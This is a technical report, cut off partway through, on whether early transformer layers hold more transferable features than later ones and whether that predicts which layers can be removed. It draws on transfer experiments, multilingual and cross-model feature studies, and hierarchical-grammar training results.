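# Why earlier transformer layers may encode more general features than later ones, and whether this predicts which layers can be removed

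## The claim and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the result of the layers before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives a range of 12 to 96 layers or more. Every layer uses memory and computing time whenever the model runs, so engineers want to know which layers a trained model can do without. Researchers who study how these models work also want to know, because the damage from removing a layer is a clue to what it contributes.

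One possible answer comes from an older observation about image networks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that networks trained on very different image tasks tend to learn the same features in their first layer, namely detectors for edges and blobs of colour. (A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network computes.) They called such features general because these features suit many datasets and tasks. They called the last layer's features specific because each output unit of an image classifier stands for one class. Similar descriptions of language models are common. For example, *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the lower layers of Qwen-3 as holding basic linguistic patterns shared by different kinds of text, and the upper layers as adapted to particular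 tasks.

That claim suggests a prediction about which layers can be removed. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) made this prediction before running their experiments. They supposed that the top layers might be unnecessary for other tasks because they are specialised for the original training objective, and that removing the lower layers could be catastrophic because the higher ones depend on them. This reasoning is called the generality argument in this report. "General" has several meanings in the literature. Unless stated otherwise, it means transferable here, so that a feature learned on one task can serve another with little loss.

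### One token's path through the model

Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a decoder-only transformer, the design of most current language models, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If "cabinet" is a single token, the model looks up its vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. A separate mechanism encodes the token's position in the text. The vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer of 2017 and can have tens of thousands in large models.

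The table entry for "cabinet" is the same whatever words precede it, so the layers supply the context. Each layer (also called a block) has an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions. It derives a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token up to and including the current one, and converts how well the query matches each key into a weight. It then multiplies a third set of vectors, the "values", by those weights and adds them up. In the example, a large weight on "keys" would help the model choose "are" over "is", because the subject is plural. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the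 original length.

Each sublayer adds its output to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper describes a layer as one that "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

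After the last layer, the model normalises the stream (rescales its numbers to a standard range) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ideally, "are" gets a much higher probability than "is".

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that every token in an encoder-only model such as BERT can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, and that the model is trained to predict hidden words from the surrounding text. In a decoder, tokens cannot attend to later ones. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, read an input with one stack and generate an output with another. The difference matters for layer removal because people use encoder-only and decoder-only models differently. Sajjad and colleagues removed layers from BERT and similar models,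 added a new output layer, and then trained what remained on a task such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Features that served only the original training objective could well be dispensable there. A decoder that has lost some layers usually still has to predict the next token, which is what its last layers learned to do.

### What deleting a layer changes

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream that layer $\ell$ receives at one position, and $f_\ell$ for everything the layer computes from it, attention and MLP together. Then

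$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

(The attention sublayer also uses the streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) The embedding is $h_1$. Applying the rule again and again through a model with $L$ layers gives a sum:

$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + \dots + f_L(h_L).$$

This looks like a list of separate contributions from which one could strike out a single item. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain why it is not: the input to each layer already contains the outputs of the layers before it. Three layers are enough to see the consequence. The intact model computes

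$$h_4 = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + f_3(h_3).$$

With layer 2 deleted, the stream $h_2$ goes straight into layer 3, and the model computes

$$h_4' = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_3(h_2).$$

Layer 3 still runs, with the same weights as before, but on $h_2$, an input that training never gave it. Subtracting one line from the other separates the two effects of the deletion:

$$h_4 - h_4' = f_2(h_2) + \bigl[f_3(h_3) - f_3(h_2)\bigr].$$

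The first term is what layer 2 would have written, and the bracket is the change in what layer 3 writes. Their sizes can be very different. Suppose the stream is a single number, $h_1 = 1$, and the three layers compute $f_1(h) = 2h$, $f_2(h) = 1$ and $f_3(h) = h^2$. In the intact model, the stream goes from 1 to 3, then to 4, then to 20. Without layer 2, it goes from 1 to 3, then to 12. Deleting layer 2 therefore lowers the output by 8, of which 1 is what layer 2 would have written and 7 is the change in what layer 3 writes. A deep model has one such bracket for every layer after the deleted one.

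Older image networks had no running sum. Three of their layers in a row compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so if the middle one is deleted, layer 3 receives the output of layer 1 directly. In a residual network, the layers after the deleted one still receive everything written to the sum before it, and the next layer's input lacks only the deleted layer's own addition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) drew this contrast for image models in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

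The equations hold for pre-norm transformers, in which each sublayer normalises the copy of the stream that it reads but not the stream itself. BERT and the original transformer are post-norm, meaning they normalise the stream after each addition, so the stream is not a simple sum of earlier outputs. Some newer designs replace the fixed sum with a learned choice of which earlier outputs each sublayer reads, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes.

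### Probes, ablation, pruning and repair

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer (the numbers the layer produces) while the model stays frozen. For example, they might train a probe on layer 5 to name each word's part of speech. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to the fact that the probe is trained separately, without reference to the model's own predictions.

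Ablation means disabling part of a network to measure what depends on it. The simplest method for a layer, zero ablation, sets $f_\ell$ to zero, so the stream passes by unchanged. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) uses this method. Mean ablation instead replaces the layer's output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the stream closer to its usual range.

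Depth pruning applies the same cut permanently, to whole layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "a shorter model of the same architecture". This model runs faster and uses less memory on ordinary hardware. The removal effect of one or more layers is the performance the model loses on a stated measure when those layers are deleted. A layer with a small removal effect tolerates removal. Researchers also use scores that take less computation and estimate a layer's importance without deleting it.

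Repair is anything done after the cut to recover performance. Gromov and colleagues call it healing and do it by fine-tuning, a short period of further training that lets the remaining layers adjust to their changed inputs. *ReplaceMe* (2025) avoids training and replaces the missing layers with a single linear map. As Su and colleagues describe it, the map acts on the MLP output of the last layer kept before the gap. The method uses least squares to find the matrix that brings the residual stream there as close as possible to what the deleted layers would have produced, then multiplies this matrix into the existing weights, so the pruned model gets no larger. A cut that starts at the first layer can't be repaired this way because no earlier layer remains to carry the map, which puts it at a disadvantage in any comparison of repaired models.

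For decoders the usual measure of performance is perplexity. Given a text of $t$ predicted tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of software documentation, warns that the figure depends on how the model splits text into tokens, and that it is not well defined for masked models such as BERT. Studies of encoders report accuracy on tasks instead, so removal costs from the two kinds of model are not in the same units.

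### The generality argument

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Early layers compute features that many tasks use.
2. Later layers compute features that fewer tasks use.
3. Deleting a layer costs more the more tasks use its features.
4. So early layers tolerate removal worse than later ones.

Transfer tests bear most directly on the first two premises. In the version that Yosinski and colleagues designed, one trains a network on task A, copies its first $n$ layers into a new network, freezes them, and trains the remaining layers on task B. If the new network does as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied features are general, at least with respect to B. If it does worse, the features may be specific to A, or the cut may have separated layers that had adapted to each other during training. To tell these apart, one also runs a control in which the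 first $n$ layers come from a network already trained on B and are frozen while the rest are retrained on B. The copied features in the control already suit B, so any loss there comes from the cut, and only the further loss in the A-to-B network counts as specificity. Premise 1 predicts little further loss at small $n$ for many varied choices of B, and premise 2 predicts that this loss grows with $n$. Probes give weaker support, since a property can be readable from a layer even if no task uses it.

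Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because they are about where a feature is useful, while premise 3 is about what happens to a particular model when the layer that computes the feature is removed. Sajjad and colleagues make the related point that earlier work on language models had uncovered the linguistic properties that different layers capture but had not shown which layers matter for a new task.

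Premise 3 can be false even if the others are true, for several reasons. Losing a feature that every task uses may do little harm if another layer also computes it, or if later layers can recompute it from the stream. Counting tasks also ignores how much each one depends on the feature. Suppose that, in a suite of 100 tasks, deleting one layer lowers every task's score by 0.1 points, while deleting another lowers a single task's score by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss is 0.1 points for the first layer and 0.5 for the second, so deleting the more specific layer does more harm. The choice of measure can also make deleting the more specific layer look worse. If the last layers of a decoder compute features useful only for next-token prediction, those features are as specific as features can be, and perplexity measures exactly the ability they serve. Finally, part of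 the loss from removing a layer comes from later layers running on unfamiliar input (the bracket in the three-layer example). The size of that part depends on how sensitive those layers are, regardless of how many tasks the deleted features served.

Testing premise 3 requires measuring, for each layer of the same model, how well its features transfer and how much performance drops when the layer is removed. A close match would not settle the question if both measurements simply changed with depth, because anything else that changes with depth would match too. Better evidence would come from comparing layers at similar depths, or from studying a model whose most transferable features are not in its earliest layers.

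The conclusion is the easiest part to check, since it only requires measuring how much performance drops when layers at different depths are removed. But it could be true for reasons unrelated to premise 3. Gromov and colleagues reach the same prediction from the residual update alone, because deleting a layer changes the input of every later layer, and an early layer has more layers after it. Large performance drops from removing early layers would fit their account and the generality argument equally well. A model whose early layers were highly transferable but could be removed with little loss in performance would count directly against premise 3.

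## What it means for a feature to be general

Researchers use "general" in at least five senses, and the generality argument does not work with all of them. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues proposed one precise definition, which judges how general a network's features are by how well they work on a second task. They added that the result depends on how similar the two tasks are. By this definition, a layer is general only with respect to a particular other task, and it may be much less general with respect to a third.

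### The transfer experiment of 2014

Yosinski and colleagues created two comparable tasks by randomly dividing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves of 500 classes, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network, a common design for images, on each half. They then ran the transfer test and its control, in which the copied layers are reused on the half they were trained on, for each number of copied layers from 1 to 7.

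A network trained on 500 classes in the ordinary way classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly. Freezing the first layer, or the first two, barely reduced accuracy in either condition. So for this pair of tasks, the second layer was about as general as the first layer's edge and colour detectors.

Accuracy fell for two reasons as more layers were copied. At three, four or five layers, most of the loss also occurred in the control, even though its copied features were the right ones for the task. The paper attributes this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers could not restore that fit while the lower ones stayed frozen. At six or seven layers, the control's accuracy was nearly back to normal, apparently because so little remained to relearn, and most of the loss in the transfer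 networks occurred because the copied features were too specific to their original task.

The loss also depends on the choice of tasks. When one half had 551 classes of man-made things and the other had 449 classes of natural things, the loss reached 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random halves. ImageNet contains 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah. A random split puts about six or seven in each half, so even a late feature that responds to cats is useful for both, but the split between man-made and natural things puts all the cats in one half.

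The control matters to anyone who deletes layers, because a deletion also separates layers that trained together. Suppose that removing a layer ruins a model's performance. The layer may have computed something that many tasks need. Or the next layer may depend on the exact form in which its input used to arrive. In the control, the copied layers kept every feature they had, and accuracy still fell. It fell most at layers 4 and 5, so co-adaptation could make a middle layer look important whatever its features are worth. (A transformer's residual stream may soften the effect.)

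Recovery after fine-tuning does not fully separate the two explanations. When the copied layers could learn along with the rest, the control network regained its lost accuracy, as expected if the problem was a mismatch between layers. But the transfer networks also regained theirs, including the part lost to specificity, and ended up 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained on the target half alone. This retraining was as long as the original training, far longer than the usual repair of a pruned language model. Even so, a model that recovers after fine-tuning may have fixed a mismatch or relearned a lost feature.

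### Five meanings of "general"

Work on language models has added other senses to the one that transfer tests measure.

| Meaning | What makes a feature general | A typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable | A network for another task can reuse it with little loss | Copy and freeze layers, then train the rest on the other task |
| Low-level | The network computes it from the raw input or its immediate surroundings | Change the word order or the distant context and see whether the activations change |
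| Abstract | It stays the same when the surface form changes | Compare activations on paraphrases or translations |
| Broadly used | The network relies on it for many kinds of input or task | Count the languages or tasks in which it is active, or disable it and see which ones suffer |
| Recurring | Separately trained networks learn it too | Match features, or distances between inputs, across networks |

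An edge detector in the first layer of an image network fits four of these descriptions, which may be why the word "general" came to be used for all of them. The detector is not abstract, because it responds to an edge at a certain angle, whatever object the edge belongs to. Other features fit some of the descriptions but not others.

Low-level features don't always transfer to other tasks. Yosinski and colleagues also tried random, untrained filters in the lower layers. These filters work directly on the pixels, as edge detectors do, but accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more.

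Low-level features do not always apply to many inputs. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small language models on five languages and found that the tokenizer often split Arabic words into short fragments, which the first layers, up to layer 3, then reassembled. A feature that joins Arabic fragments is very low-level, but it is useless for a Chinese sentence. By contrast, a feature that is active on every comma applies to a very wide range of inputs but is not abstract.

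Recurrence is more closely linked to transfer. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (Magill, Qureshi and de Haan, 2018) argued that if one representation works well for many tasks, networks trained on any of those tasks should learn it. The paper therefore called a layer general if networks trained on different tasks learn similar versions of it. Its networks had four hidden layers, and each solved Poisson's equation for the electric potential in a square with a charge at a given position. Across networks trained with different charge positions, the first layers were alike and deeper layers were progressively less so. Transfer tests modelled on those from 2014 showed the same trends.

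Two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Networks 20 units wide that solved the same equation from different random starting weights still differed from one another in about 15% of the components of their third and fourth layers. Magill and colleagues therefore measured reproducibility (agreement between networks with the same task) separately from specificity (the further disagreement when the tasks differ).

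Comparisons between language models rarely show whether the features they share would also transfer to other tasks, because most of the models train on much the same task, next-token prediction. A feature can recur across models without transferring. For example, two classifiers trained on the same 500 classes both have an output unit for tabby cats, and such units are the standard example of specific features.

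### Which layers share features across languages

Multilingual models are a difficult case for the idea that earlier layers encode more general features. "Small", "petit" and "小" are different tokens, so each has its own row in the embedding matrix. If a model represents their shared meaning with a single feature, some layer has to compute that feature.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for that point in Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. Their prompts had one obvious continuation, such as the Chinese word for the French "fleur" (flower). They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability for each possible next token, based on what the stream contains so far. In the 80-layer model, the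 probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary through layer 40. The English word "flower" was the most probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

On their interpretation, the early layers assemble tokens into words and larger units, the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages, and the last layers turn the concept into a word in the required language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applied the same lens to BLOOM, another multilingual model, and found a mixture of mostly European languages in the middle-to-upper layers, so the lean towards English is not universal.

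The logit lens detects only information that already resembles a prediction. Wendler and colleagues calculated that most of the residual stream was not aligned with the vocabulary until about layer 70. Near-uniform predictions in the first 40 layers are therefore weak evidence that those layers have no features shared across languages.

Anthropic researchers compared features directly in a 2025 article on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each paragraph. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline, to account for features that are active in any text, such as those for commas. Translations shared many features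 in the middle of the model and few at the beginning and end.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the shared features. They prompted it for the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages, then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The swap needed about four times the features' natural strength, so it shows that the features can produce this behavior in all three languages, but not that they fully account for it in normal operation.

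Harrasse and colleagues measured breadth of use. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s active sequences that are in language $l$, then its score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f).$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1. In 12-layer models, the average score (weighted by how often each feature is active) was low in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle and fell again near the output. This held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and also in a model trained without any English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. The score did not rise and fall this way in a four-layer model.

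One explanation is that languages differ most in their smallest building blocks. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) assumes that languages share their upper-level rules for building sentences but not their lower-level ones, and derives from this that a network's representations of translations should be most similar near its middle layers. The representations of English and Polish text in OLMo-3-7B, a trained language model, fit this prediction.

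#### Evidence against a language-neutral middle

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the idea that the middle layers stop encoding which language a text is in. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each of 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions. In the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences lay closest to the centre of their own language's cluster, even though the content was the same across languages. They also trained a classifier to tell about 200 languages apart. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

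Harrasse and colleagues examined the same model and found their usual rise and fall. The two results are compatible because the stream at each position has 2,048 numbers, enough to hold both a shared meaning and a record of the language. The model needs that record to answer in the right language. Martins and Dunn do not rule out shared concepts in the middle layers. They propose that language identity is "more or less strongly expressed" from layer to layer, rather than being present in some layers and absent from others. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports larger differences between layers in other model families, with language information weakening in the middle layers and staying strong in the final ones.

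It is less clear how early the sharing begins. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) grouped activations into clusters and measured how much more an English sentence had in common with its Mandarin translation than with a random Mandarin sentence. Counting layers from 0, this difference peaked at layer 2 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. In three Qwen3 models it peaked at layers 7, 8 and 10, the last in a 64-layer model. GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, showed almost no difference at any layer.

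*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise finds features shared by 9 to 15 languages in the early to middle layers, and language-specific features in the middle to late layers. Even Harrasse and colleagues found that layer 0 sometimes links words with the same meaning across languages, if the tokenizer doesn't split them.

The evidence that the last layers are specialised is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the first layers are general. Most of these studies find that the last layers specialise in the output language. Sharing across languages is broadest somewhere before those layers, in the middle of the network on some measures and in the first third on others. None of the studies finds that sharing peaks at the very first layer.

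### Which layers match across separately trained models

Individual features match best between models in the middle layers. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They paired features that were active on the same tokens in two models, then compared how the paired features were arranged in each model. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, both near the middle, scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairing. Early layers scored much lower, and layer 0 did no better than chance. For the same two models, *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports a peak of 0.73 in the middle, about 0.35 in the early layers and 0.37 at the last layer of the larger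 model.

The method may favour middle layers. Lan and colleagues discarded feature pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces and line breaks, because these lowered the scores, but such surface features could be a large part of what early layers have in common. After this and other filters, they typically kept about a fifth of all pairs.

Comparing whole layers gives nearly the opposite profile. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) tests whether two models agree on which texts are similar. The average correlation between models was 0.90 or more at the embedding, fell to its lowest point at a quarter of the depth, and was 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle and about 0.65 at the last layer. The paper discounts the high value at the embedding because texts that contain the same words will be close together there in any model.

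Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, support that reading with results from 16 models. They gave one model intact sentences and another model altered versions. In the first layer, scrambling the word order hardly reduced the agreement between models, and paraphrasing reduced it more. Near the output, agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences. Agreement between the early layers of different models therefore depends mainly on which words are present, while agreement between later layers depends more on what the sentence means. Even in later layers, the agreement was coarse. On ordinary web text, it was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

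Any layer-by-layer similarity profile also needs a comparison with untrained networks. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), two common similarity measures rated the middle layers of randomly initialised models as more alike than those of trained models, but a measure that compares nearest neighbours did not. So far, recurrence does not distinguish the early layers, because they match well when shared vocabulary raises the similarity score but poorly when the comparison is based on shared concepts.

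### The meanings that the generality argument needs

The generality argument relies on two of the five meanings of "general". Researchers usually support its first two premises with transfer tests, so there "general" means transferable. The third premise is that deleting a layer harms performance more when more tasks use its features, so there "general" means broadly used within the model that loses the layer.

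A transfer test measures how useful a feature is to newly trained layers, but the damage from deleting it depends on how the model's existing layers use it. A late feature that helps turn a concept into a French word may be useless for Chinese, but the model's French output can still depend on it. Conversely, a feature may transfer well to a task on which nobody evaluates the pruned model, so its loss goes unnoticed. Transferability therefore predicts which layers can be removed only if transferable features are also, by and large, the ones that the model's own later layers use most widely.

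The argument doesn't need the other meanings. Whether a feature is low-level matters only if later layers build on it, and then that dependence explains the damage from removal, whether or not the feature is general. Recurrence shows that training tends to produce a feature, but not that a particular model lacks a second copy of it. The argument doesn't require abstraction either, but the multilingual results still complicate it. If breadth of use means use across languages, the broadest features lie some way above the first layer, and the argument predicts that the damage from removal peaks there instead of declining steadily from the first layer to the last. In Llama-3.1-8B that peak might come as early as layer 2, which would be hard to tell from a steady decline. In the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues, removing layer 5 or 6 should do more damage than removing layer 1.

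## Why training might place general features first

Premises 1 and 2 describe trained networks, and the design of a transformer does not guarantee them. Every layer has the same structure, so any difference in what the layers compute must come from their position in the stack and from training. The arguments for the premises are based on how features depend on one another, how often a feature is useful, and what the output requires.

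### Composition

A layer can use only what the residual stream already contains, so the network has to compute a feature's building blocks before the feature itself. Premise 1 follows only if we also assume that these building blocks serve more purposes than the features built on them. For example, a feature that marks a noun as plural can help a model choose "are" over "is" or "they" over "it", while a feature that predicts a plural verb helps only with the first choice.

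A small artificial language shows the order of steps. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, describe the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars for generating sentences. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, the root of a tree. A rule replaces it with a fixed number of lower-level symbols, other rules replace each of those, and so on down to the last level, whose symbols are the tokens. Each symbol has several equally likely rules, but no two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to its hidden symbols. Here is a grammar of this kind with two levels of rules:

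| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Upper | P → A B or C C; Q → B C or A A; R → C A or B B |
| Lower | A → x y or y x; B → y z or z y; C → z x or x z |

If the root is P, one possible sentence is "x y z y", made from A followed by B. Suppose a model has read "x y z" and has to predict the last token. The z could start "z y", which comes from B, or "z x", which comes from C, so the lower rules alone leave two candidates. Under the upper rules, A can come before A or B but never before C, so the second half must be B and the last token must be y. To apply that rule, the model must first identify "x y" as A. It needs both tokens to do this, because C can also start with x and B can also end with y.

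In a transformer, the first layer could use attention to bring the x to the second position and turn the pair into A there. The second layer could then fetch A from that position while processing the z. A single layer could avoid hidden symbols by memorising the answer for each of the 18 possible three-token openings, but the number of openings grows exponentially with their length. By the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, once the model can infer the hidden symbols, only five symbols matter for the last token of a 16-token sentence with four levels of rules.

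Building blocks are also used more often in such a grammar. Producing a 16-token sentence means applying a lowest-level rule eight times and a top-level rule once. Since every level has the same number of rules, the average lowest-level rule is used eight times as often as the average top-level rule.

Transformers trained on grammars like this one roughly follow the expected order. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer encoders to fill in a missing token in 16-token sentences with four levels of rules. Probes on each layer could identify a token's ancestors in the tree up to that layer's level, but did worse on higher ancestors. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that the first layer of a five-layer decoder encodes the parent of each pair of tokens, like A in the example, and the second layer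 encodes the grandparent of each group of four. Later layers matched the levels less closely, with layer 3 already encoding part of what they expected only in layer 4. For convolutional networks, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer can learn a stand-in for the rules of the matching level.

Composition sets only the earliest layer at which a feature can appear. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, so any layer could compute a feature that depends only on the current token, which weakens the argument. The encoders and the decoder just described had exactly as many layers as their grammars had levels, which left little room for delay. The objection is partly answered by the fact that a building block has to come before the earliest feature that uses it, unless the model computes it twice.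 The more features use a building block, the earlier it is likely to be needed. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, transformers with more layers than their grammar required spread the same sequence of steps over the extra depth, which is some evidence that the order holds even when there is room for delay.

A feature that comes early in the sequence may still not be useful for other tasks. For example, the rule that turns "x y" into A is useless in a language where x and y combine differently.

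The training objective may also affect where a model handles sentence structure. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small decoders and masked models on the Random Hierarchy Model and scored each layer by how much its attention patterns varied with the tokens' places in the sentence's tree. When sentences followed known rules but had unfamiliar symbol frequencies, the first layer of the six-layer decoder and the last layer of the masked model scored highest, both at 0.51. When sentences combined known rules in new ways, the decoder's second layer (0.49) scored above its first (0.24), and the masked model's last layer again scored highest.

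Liu concludes that decoders concentrate this processing in early layers and masked models in late ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probe results, because a high score means only that a layer's attention is sensitive to structure. It doesn't show which level of the grammar the layer encodes, so the layer's features could be general or specific. The evidence is also correlational, because Liu did not disable or alter any layer.

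### Reuse, and the order in which layers settle

Training updates each weight using gradients averaged over many examples. (A gradient shows how the loss would change if the weight moved.) A feature that helps on half of the examples therefore gets an average gradient 50 times as large as one that helps on 1%, if both help equally each time. Optimisers such as Adam narrow this gap by rescaling the updates, but a network should still learn widely useful features early in training.

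But "early" here means early in training. The average doesn't depend on depth, so a late layer could learn the feature just as well as an early one. For example, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that a GPT model's loss on data with only low-order interactions, those among few tokens, stopped improving within the first 500 training steps. Its loss on data with higher-order interactions kept falling throughout training. These losses are for the whole model, so they don't show which layers did the learning.

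Models also learn the levels of a grammar in order. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that to infer hidden symbols up to level $\ell$, counting upwards from the tokens, a transformer needs more than about

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

training sentences. Here $v$ is the number of symbols at each level, $m$ is the number of rules per symbol, and $f$ is the share of possible expansions that the rules use. With six rules per symbol, each further level takes 36 times as many sentences. The loss of a four-layer transformer trained on such a grammar did fall in stages, one per level. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports the same staged learning for dense grammars, in which the number of rules per symbol grows with the vocabulary. In these experiments, the features that come first in time also tend to come first in depth. Composition is enough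 to explain the depth, because the higher rules take the lower symbols as their input.

Reuse can explain depth by itself only if early layers finish learning first. *SVCCA* (2017) reported that networks "broadly converge bottom up". In *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery looked for this pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. At five sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they compared what each sublayer wrote to the stream during training with what it wrote at the end. Earlier layers came to resemble their final state sooner at every size. In the largest model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training, so the differences between layers were short-lived. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), using a different measure of similarity, found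 that only the first two layers settled before the end of training.

Comparisons of activations are biased towards showing that earlier layers settle first. A layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a late layer's activations can keep changing as long as the earlier layers do, even if its own weights have stopped changing. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing attention weights directly, and it also found that the first layer approached its final state soonest. But this order isn't universal. According to the gradient calculations in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), the second layer of a minimal two-layer model learns its part of the solution first.

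Researchers also disagree about why early layers settle sooner. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes this to flatter minima, where the loss changes little as these layers' weights move, making their gradients more stable. It also finds that shallower layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the function the network is fitting. This could explain why reusability depends on depth, but only if many tasks share those parts. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) raises the possibility that early layers stop changing because the gradients that reach them have become too small. *On architectural choices in deep learning* (2017) starts from the opposite premise, that training moves the lower layers more slowly, and argues that this makes their weights easier to carry over from one task to another.

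### Pressure from the output

The last layers have to produce the training target, so they can discard information that the target doesn't require. For example, the colour of an animal's fur may help an image classifier's middle layers recognise a cat, but the classifier's output is only a score for each class. If the late layers discard the colour, they are less useful for any task that depends on it.

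Some evidence suggests that this pressure works backwards from the output. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a phase of training in which the top layers compress their representations before the lower layers do. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked roughly how many dimensions each layer's activations occupied while transformers learned eight tasks. In all 32 combinations of task and model size, this number fell most in the layers nearest the output. At the low point in one four-layer model, activations occupied about 8.2 dimensions in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Once the model had learned the task, the middle layers expanded again but the last layer stayed compressed. The paper treats this as evidence against features building from the bottom up, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests because a layer's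 activations can compress long before the layer reaches its final form.

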